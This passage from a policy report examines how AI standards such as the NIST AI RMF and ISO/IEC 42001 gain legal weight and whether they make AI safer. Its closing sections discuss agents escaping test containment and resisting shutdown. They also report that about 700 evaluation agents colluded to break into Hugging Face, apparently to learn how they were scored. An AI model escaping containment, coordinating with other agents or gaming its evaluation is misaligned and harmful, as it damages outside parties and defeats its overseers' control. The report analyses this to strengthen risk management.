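If Congress overrode state AI laws but kept California's duty to publish in federal law, standards would retain most of the legal weight that SB 53 gives them. If it only barred state rules, NIST's guidance would become voluntary again for companies with no contract requiring it.

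### Government contracts

Public buyers can also make guidance binding through their contracts, and the US government is using its contracts to pursue political aims as well. Arnold & Porter says developers that sell large language models to the government will have to show that the models are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Wiley expects agencies to start using the term SI when they invite bids, so suppliers may first see the new term there.

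Under the UK's Procurement Act 2023, a public body can generally refer to a purely British standard only where no international equivalent exists, and it must accept equivalent standards from abroad. A hospital could therefore ask for BS 30440, the standard for healthcare AI, if it also accepted comparable evidence from a foreign supplier.

The National Health Service has gone further for health software, whether or not it uses AI. Its clinical safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, require the maker of a product and the hospital that installs it each to keep a record of hazards and make a documented case that the product is safe. Their legal basis is the Health and Social Care Act 2012. For Westmoor's X-ray tool, these standards probably matter more in practice than anything in BSI's AI catalogue.

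### Negligence

Someone injured by an AI system might sue its maker or user for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. No reported judgment appears to have depended on the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 yet, but courts have dealt with similar questions about older technology, and their answers suggest how such a case might go.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 American case, two tugs without working radios missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not provide radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer that followed its industry's usual practice could be held liable for the same reason.

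English courts have treated standards as evidence of what is reasonable. In *Ward v The Ritz Hotel*, a guest fell from a balcony whose balustrade was lower than a British Standard recommended. The standard was not law, but the Court of Appeal gave it considerable weight and found for the guest. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), the Supreme Court mostly protected employers who had kept factory noise within the limit in an official code, although some workers could still lose hearing below it.

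The noise code gave a figure of 90 decibels, which a judge could compare with the noise level in a factory. The AI RMF has no such figure, so a judge has much less basis for assessing a developer that says it followed the framework. A developer that set its own limit and exceeded it may be in a worse position, because the claimant can use the developer's records against it.

### British regulators without a general AI law

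Britain has no general AI law. Since publishing a policy paper in March 2023, the government has asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. These regulators include the Information Commissioner for personal data, Ofcom for communications, and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance.

The paper suggested that regulators introduce standards in layers. They would start with general standards that suit any sector, such as those on management systems, then add standards on particular problems such as bias, and finally technical standards for their own industry. Guidance for regulators in February 2024 also pointed them to international AI standards. A regulator can use standards to tell companies what good practice looks like without writing its own rules, but a company that ignores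 a standard breaks the law only if it also breaches the existing law that the regulator enforces.

Ministers can give some standards a firmer status by "designating" them for certain products. A manufacturer that follows a designated standard gains a presumption of conformity in Great Britain, much as it would in the EU. These products include medical devices, so the maker of the X-ray tool can use designated standards to support its case to the medicines regulator. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot has no equivalent, because no British statute sets AI requirements for a designated standard to support.

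## Does following the guidance make AI safer?

A law that rewards companies for following the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 assumes that the guidance works. The guidance works only if organisations use it, it changes what they do, and those changes reduce harm. If Westmoor hospital says it follows the AI RMF but would have tested its X-ray tool on bedside images anyway, the hospital counts towards adoption, but the framework has not made its patients safer.

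### How many organisations use it?

In August 2025 FocalData polled over 850 business leaders about AI on BSI's behalf. Only 24% said their organisation had an AI governance programme, according to BSI's *Firms ‘sleepwalking’ into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025). Among organisations with at least 250 staff, the figure was 34%.

A governance programme does not have to follow any standard. BSI's *Trust in AI* (2025), the full report on the research, adds that 26% of leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001. That is slightly more than the share with a governance programme of any kind, so some of those steps must have been small.

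Other surveys have very different results because their questions differ. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) presents its results alongside those of the AI Company Data Initiative, which covers 3,000 companies, and the technology publisher Foundry, which surveyed 662 IT leaders and 249 business users.

| What the organisation has | Share | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An AI strategy aligned with a formal governance framework | 13% | AI Company Data Initiative |
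| An AI governance programme | 24% | BSI |
| Formal processes that control AI use | 47% | BSI |
| A formal process for approving AI | 53% | Foundry |
| An AI steering committee or taskforce, or the intention to set one up | 83% | Foundry |

People can cite the first row as evidence that AI governance is rare, or the last as evidence that it is normal, but neither row measures how many organisations follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

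BSI's 2025 press release and full report also disagree on some figures. The release says that only 24% of leaders report monitoring of employees' AI use, while the report says nearly the opposite, that 24% admit there is no monitoring. The release names seven countries for the August poll, but the report counts eight. Eight is probably right, because the report gives results for India, which the release leaves out.

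The share of leaders who said formal processes control AI use rose from 15% to 47% between February and August 2025. Over the same period, the share with a process for assessing AI risks rose only from 28% to 30%, and the share aware of none of the listed processes rose from 12% to 19%. A change in who answered, or in how they understood the question, seems more likely than a tripling of formal control in six months.

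#### From 24% to 38%

BSI's *Human by Design* (2026) reports that 38% of organisations have an AI governance programme. The figure comes from a related BSI study, *The cost of AI failure*, and seems to be based on a poll of 1,287 business leaders in nine markets.

Chance alone can't explain the rise from 24%. If both polls were random samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 10 to 18 percentage points. A larger share of large organisations in the new sample can't fully explain the rise either. In 2025 the rate was 34% for large organisations and 16% for small and medium-sized ones, so even a sample of only large organisations would have produced a rate of 34%.

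The mix of countries could still account for part of the 14-point rise, because leaders in different countries answer very differently. In 2025, 87% of leaders in India expected to spend more on AI the following year, compared with 36% in Japan. A few more respondents from enthusiastic countries would raise the average even if no company had changed its practice. Governance programmes have probably become more common, but 14 points is a poor estimate of how much.

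BSI also has a commercial interest in these numbers, and its July 2026 report ends by recommending several BSI services. This makes it more important for BSI to publish the questions and the make-up of each sample, though it doesn't mean the polls are wrong.

There is no comparable count for the AI RMF, because organisations can use it without telling NIST. Some vendors' websites give percentages for its adoption, but a percentage is not useful evidence without the sample, the date and the wording of the question.

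### What does "75% had an AI failure" mean?

BSI's 2026 research reported that 75% of organisations experienced an AI failure in the past year. *Human by Design* repeats the figure without defining a failure, so it might include anything from a chatbot inventing a reference to a system leaking thousands of customers' records. In the 2025 poll, 32% of leaders agreed that AI had been a source of risk or weakness for their business. That was a different question, so the two figures don't show that failures more than doubled.

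A survey commissioned by IBM, which sells AI governance software, found a higher rate even though its criterion seems stricter. The polling company Censuswide asked 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and four in five said an AI-related incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the previous year. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, notes that these are executives' reports, not an independent audit. The survey covered only organisations with at least 1,000 employees, which run more systems and so have more chances to get something wrong.

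BSI's two figures don't show that failures happen because so few organisations have a governance programme. If both figures came from the same 100 organisations, 38 would have a programme and 75 would have had a failure, but we still wouldn't know how many of the 38 were among the 75.

| | Failures among the 38 with a programme | Failures among the 62 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Most favourable to governance | 13 (34%) | 62 (100%) |
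| Least favourable to governance | 38 (100%) | 37 (60%) |

Both rows add up to 75 failures. BSI could show which row is closer to the truth by publishing the failure rate for each group. Those rates still might not show whether a programme makes AI safer, because an organisation with a programme may use more AI or be better at noticing when it goes wrong.

### Does using the guidance change what organisations do?

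Surveys suggest that many organisations lack basics that the guidance calls for, such as being ready to switch a system off (MANAGE 2.4 in the AI RMF). When ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and risk, polled professionals in those fields in Europe in 2026, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system in a security incident. Only 21% said it could do so within half an hour. ISACA also found that 71% of organisations had not run exercises in responding to AI incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*).

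More organisations may now have a process for managing AI incidents. In BSI's 2025 poll, 29% of leaders said their organisation had one. Mills (2026) reports 47% from BSI's October 2026 study in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*. Mills also gives the wrong date, August 2026, for when the EU's duties on high-risk AI take effect, so it would be wise to check the 47% against BSI's own report.

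Incidents seem to be a fairly weak prompt for organisations to change their AI governance. In the IBM survey, 40% of the organisations where an incident had reached top leadership said they changed their AI governance policy or framework in response. Some of the others may already have had good policies, but probably not all of them.

None of these figures compares organisations that follow the guidance with similar ones that don't, so they can't show whether it makes AI safer. BSI asked the same leaders about ISO/IEC 42001 and about their processes for risk and incidents, so it could check whether companies that adopt the standard are more likely to have those processes. A positive result would be mildly encouraging, but careful companies are more likely to adopt a standard anyway. A proper study would follow companies from before they adopted it and compare them with companies that started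 out the same but didn't adopt it.

In its July 2026 report, BSI compared ways of assigning responsibility for AI, such as a chief AI officer, a governance council and ownership by business units. It writes that there is "little evidence" that any one of them consistently outperforms the others or is the best at preventing governance failures. The comparison did not evaluate ISO/IEC 42001, which leaves the choice of arrangement to the organisation.

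### Has harm fallen?

Researchers can't tell whether harm from AI has fallen, because nobody counts it reliably. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* describes the main public collections, the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor and the AI Incident Database, as valuable for surveying the range of incidents but too patchy for tracking them systematically. Both rely partly on crowdsourcing and don't record incidents consistently.

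The AI Incident Database added 179 incidents between August and October 2026, according to Mills. That number could rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists take more interest. To calculate a rate, researchers would also need usage figures, which companies rarely publish.

Better management can increase the number of recorded incidents, even when fewer occur. Suppose two companies each have 50 incidents a year. One follows ISO/IEC 42001, gives customers a way to report harm, and records 40 of its incidents. The other has no such channel and records 10. A researcher who compared the records would conclude that the standard quadruples the number of incidents. If the first company then halved its real incidents to 25 and still recorded 80% of them, it would report 20, twice as many as the other company.

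### What happened with older management standards

Researchers have much better evidence on whether management standards reduce workplace injuries, because employers in many countries have to record those injuries. The results are more favourable to the standards than a sceptic might expect.

*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) studied OHSAS 18001, a workplace safety standard that BSI published and ISO 45001 later replaced. It combined data from certification companies with US government injury records. Workplaces that sought certification were already safer than others, so the selection problem arises here too, and simply comparing certified and uncertified workplaces would considerably overstate the effect of certification. But after certification, their injury and illness cases also fell by about 20% compared with similar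 workplaces.

The evidence on ISO 9001, the quality standard, is more mixed. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California to compare those that adopted the standard with matched companies that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and payrolls grew faster. Their injury rates declined slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

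The difference makes sense because OHSAS 18001 was meant to prevent injuries, while ISO 9001 was meant to give customers what they ordered. Any safety gain from ISO 9001 was a side effect. ISO/IEC 42001 falls somewhere between the two. Safety is only one of the 11 objectives it suggests, so a company that concentrates on fairness or privacy might improve those without making anyone physically safer.

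Information security is the closest field to AI, but the evidence there is weaker. Much of the research on ISO/IEC 27001 is about profits, productivity or share prices, partly because companies don't publicise their breaches. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply, so the scheme surely explains only part of that difference. Cyber Essentials specifies five technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt software updates, and leaves much less to the organisation's judgement than ISO/IEC 42001 does.

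*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The researchers worked with the regulator to change this for a random group of factories. A central fund paid the auditors, the regulator assigned them at random, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

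Organizations still choose and pay the certifiers of their AI management systems, much as clients did under the old audit arrangement in Gujarat. Accreditation makes the AI arrangement stricter than the one in Gujarat was. But the experiment suggests that a government that wanted more from AI audits could change who picks the auditor without rewriting the standard.

It is uncertain how far all this applies to AI. Factory managers know what counts as an injury, have years of records and see the same hazards every week, whereas a developer's next model may fail in a way that no earlier one did. It seems reasonable to expect the guidance to help modestly with familiar, frequent problems, such as a tool that does badly on one group of patients, and much less with new ones.

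### Criticisms and replies

The most common complaint is that the guidance checks process rather than results. The same complaint underlies the argument over whether to certify organisations or products. It is fair for frequent harms. Westmoor, for example, can count missed cases, so good paperwork does not excuse a hospital with a high miss rate.

A developer's safety record is a poor measure of its risk of causing a rare disaster. If its practices carry a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. With practices ten times as safe, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore only weak evidence that a developer is the safer kind, and waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for a catastrophe. So its precautions have to be checked in advance. This is a reason to have process standards, but not ones that let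 the developer decide which precautions are enough.

Critics also say that standards take too long. ISO usually takes three years to produce one, and several generations of AI models appear in that time. Speed matters less for a management standard, because it contains so little about technology. A rule that somebody must review risks after a significant change is as sensible for an agent as it was for a spam filter. Lists of tests and attacks go out of date much faster, and NIST's quicker procedure ought to suit them. But NIST has not finished its guidelines on misuse almost two years after the second draft, and the AI RMF predates most of the systems people now worry about, so votes and committees are evidently not the only cause of delay.

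Industry's strong presence on the committees is easier to document. In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the 143 members it identified on JTC 21, the European AI committee, worked for companies or consultancies. About 9% came from civil society. Companies know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards, so a committee without them would write worse standards. The imbalance matters more for requirements that cost money, such as testing by outsiders, than for vocabulary. Paying for the time and travel of patients' groups and unions would help, because most of them cannot spare an expert for three years of meetings.

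The paywall has a reasonable defence too, because sales make BSI less dependent on government grants or on sponsors with an interest in the text. The price is trivial for a company about to pay for an audit, but it is a bigger obstacle for everyone else, especially once a law refers to the standard. Under Colorado's original AI act, a rejected job applicant would have had to buy ISO/IEC 42001 to check whether the employer had followed it. A government that gives a standard legal weight could reasonably pay for the public to read it.

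The last criticism, and the hardest to answer, is that the guidance deals poorly with the most capable general-purpose models. NIST's Generative AI Profile leaves out speculative risks, NIST's misuse guidelines leave out accidents, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't single out any kind of model. General guidance still applies to advanced systems, but it gives their developers little help.

### Outsiders' attempts to fill the gap

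The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has written profiles of the AI RMF. NIST allows anyone to write profiles, but it has not adopted these.

The first Berkeley profile, for general-purpose AI, came out in November 2023, and the centre has updated it since. It covers NIST's subcategories and highlights those that matter most for large models. Under MAP 1.5, where NIST asks only for a documented risk tolerance, developers following the profile set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. Under MAP 5.1, they consider whether a model could have catastrophic effects. Under MEASURE 3.2, they track important risks they can't yet measure, including the risk that a model learns the wrong objective. They revisit these steps before each major decision to continue, such as starting a large training run.

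In 2026 the centre added a profile for agents. It covers agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, obtain permissions they shouldn't have, or resist attempts to shut them down.

Other researchers have borrowed from older industries. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) want a developer to state how much risk it will tolerate, then choose risk indicators, such as a model's score on a hacking test, and control indicators, such as how well containment holds up. If a risk indicator reaches a certain level, the matching control indicator has to reach a level that keeps the total risk within the tolerance.

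An invented example shows what this adds. A developer runs 10,000 tests of its agents a year, and expects an agent to try to leave the test environment in one test out of 1,000. That makes ten attempts a year. If the developer will tolerate one escape in ten years, its containment has to stop 99% of attempts:

10 attempts × 1% that succeed = 0.1 escapes a year

Suppose a new model makes an attempt in one test out of 100. That makes 100 attempts a year, and the containment has to stop 99.9% of them. If it can't, the developer has to improve it or delay testing. Under the AI RMF alone, the developer could keep the same containment and describe the remaining risk as tolerable.

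The method's inputs are weak because nobody knows how often a new model will try to escape until somebody runs it. The calculation also assumes that each attempt is independent. If one agent finds a way out and others can learn of it, the chance of hundreds of escapes is similar to the small chance of one. The method is still useful because it requires the developer to write down assumptions that outsiders can challenge.

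### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

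This case is a good test of the guidance because an outsider suffered real harm while the developer was testing a model's dangerous capabilities, as NIST tells developers to do. The comparison below is an inference from the wording of the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, not a finding by METR, NIST or ISO. It makes no assumption about which of the two OpenAI followed.

| Provision | What the organisation does | How well it fits |
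|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, MEASURE 2.6 | Shows that the system can fail safely and that its remaining risk is tolerable | Partly: the aim fits, but the organisation shows this before deployment, and these agents were still under test |
| AI RMF, MEASURE 2.4 | Monitors how the system behaves in production | Poorly: an evaluation is not production |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 2.4 | Can switch off a system that departs from its intended use | Well, though NIST doesn't say how fast |
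| AI RMF, MANAGE 4.3 | Tells affected communities about incidents and follows a process for recovery | Well |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6, risk assessment | Assesses consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies | Well, if somebody thinks of the danger |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6, impact assessment | Considers deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse | Poorly: nobody had deployed or misused the agents |
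| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.6.2.8 | Decides when to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use | Partly: logs during testing are optional |
| ISO/IEC 42001, control A.8.4 | Plans how to tell the system's users about incidents | Poorly: Hugging Face was a victim of these agents, not their user |

Most of the poor fits arise because both documents assume that danger begins when people start to use a system, and treat testing as the way to find risks beforehand. But testing a model that can attack computers is itself a risk to people outside the company. The AI RMF goes further in one passage, which recommends that developers stop work on a system whose risks are unacceptable, but a developer would have had to recognise the problem first.

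The guidance could plausibly have prevented the break-in. A team doing a thorough risk assessment might have asked what would happen if the isolation failed, realised that the agents could then reach other companies' systems, and asked an outside specialist to attack the test environment before the agents went in. Neither document rules this out, and a good auditor might ask for it.

The opposite story is at least as plausible. The team believes the agents are isolated and rates an escape as unlikely, a manager accepts the remaining risk, and every record is in order. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor with a couple of weeks for the whole company reads the assessment but doesn't test the isolation, because the audit doesn't require it. A certificate limited to the products a developer sells might not cover models under evaluation.

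The guidance would more likely have helped to limit the damage once the attack was under way, and to prevent a repeat. An organisation that had rehearsed MANAGE 2.4 would know who can stop a large group of agents and how long it takes. Most of the professionals in ISACA's poll did not know this about their own systems. Faster action could have kept the number of agents involved below 700. Afterwards, clause 10 of ISO/IEC 42001 would have required a certified developer to look for the cause and check whether the same fault existed elsewhere.

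The Berkeley profile for agents and the calculation proposed by Campos and colleagues come closer, since both start from the possibility that a model does something its developer never intended. NIST and two US security agencies also came closer with the ten voluntary practices for control incidents they published in October 2026, three months after the break-in.
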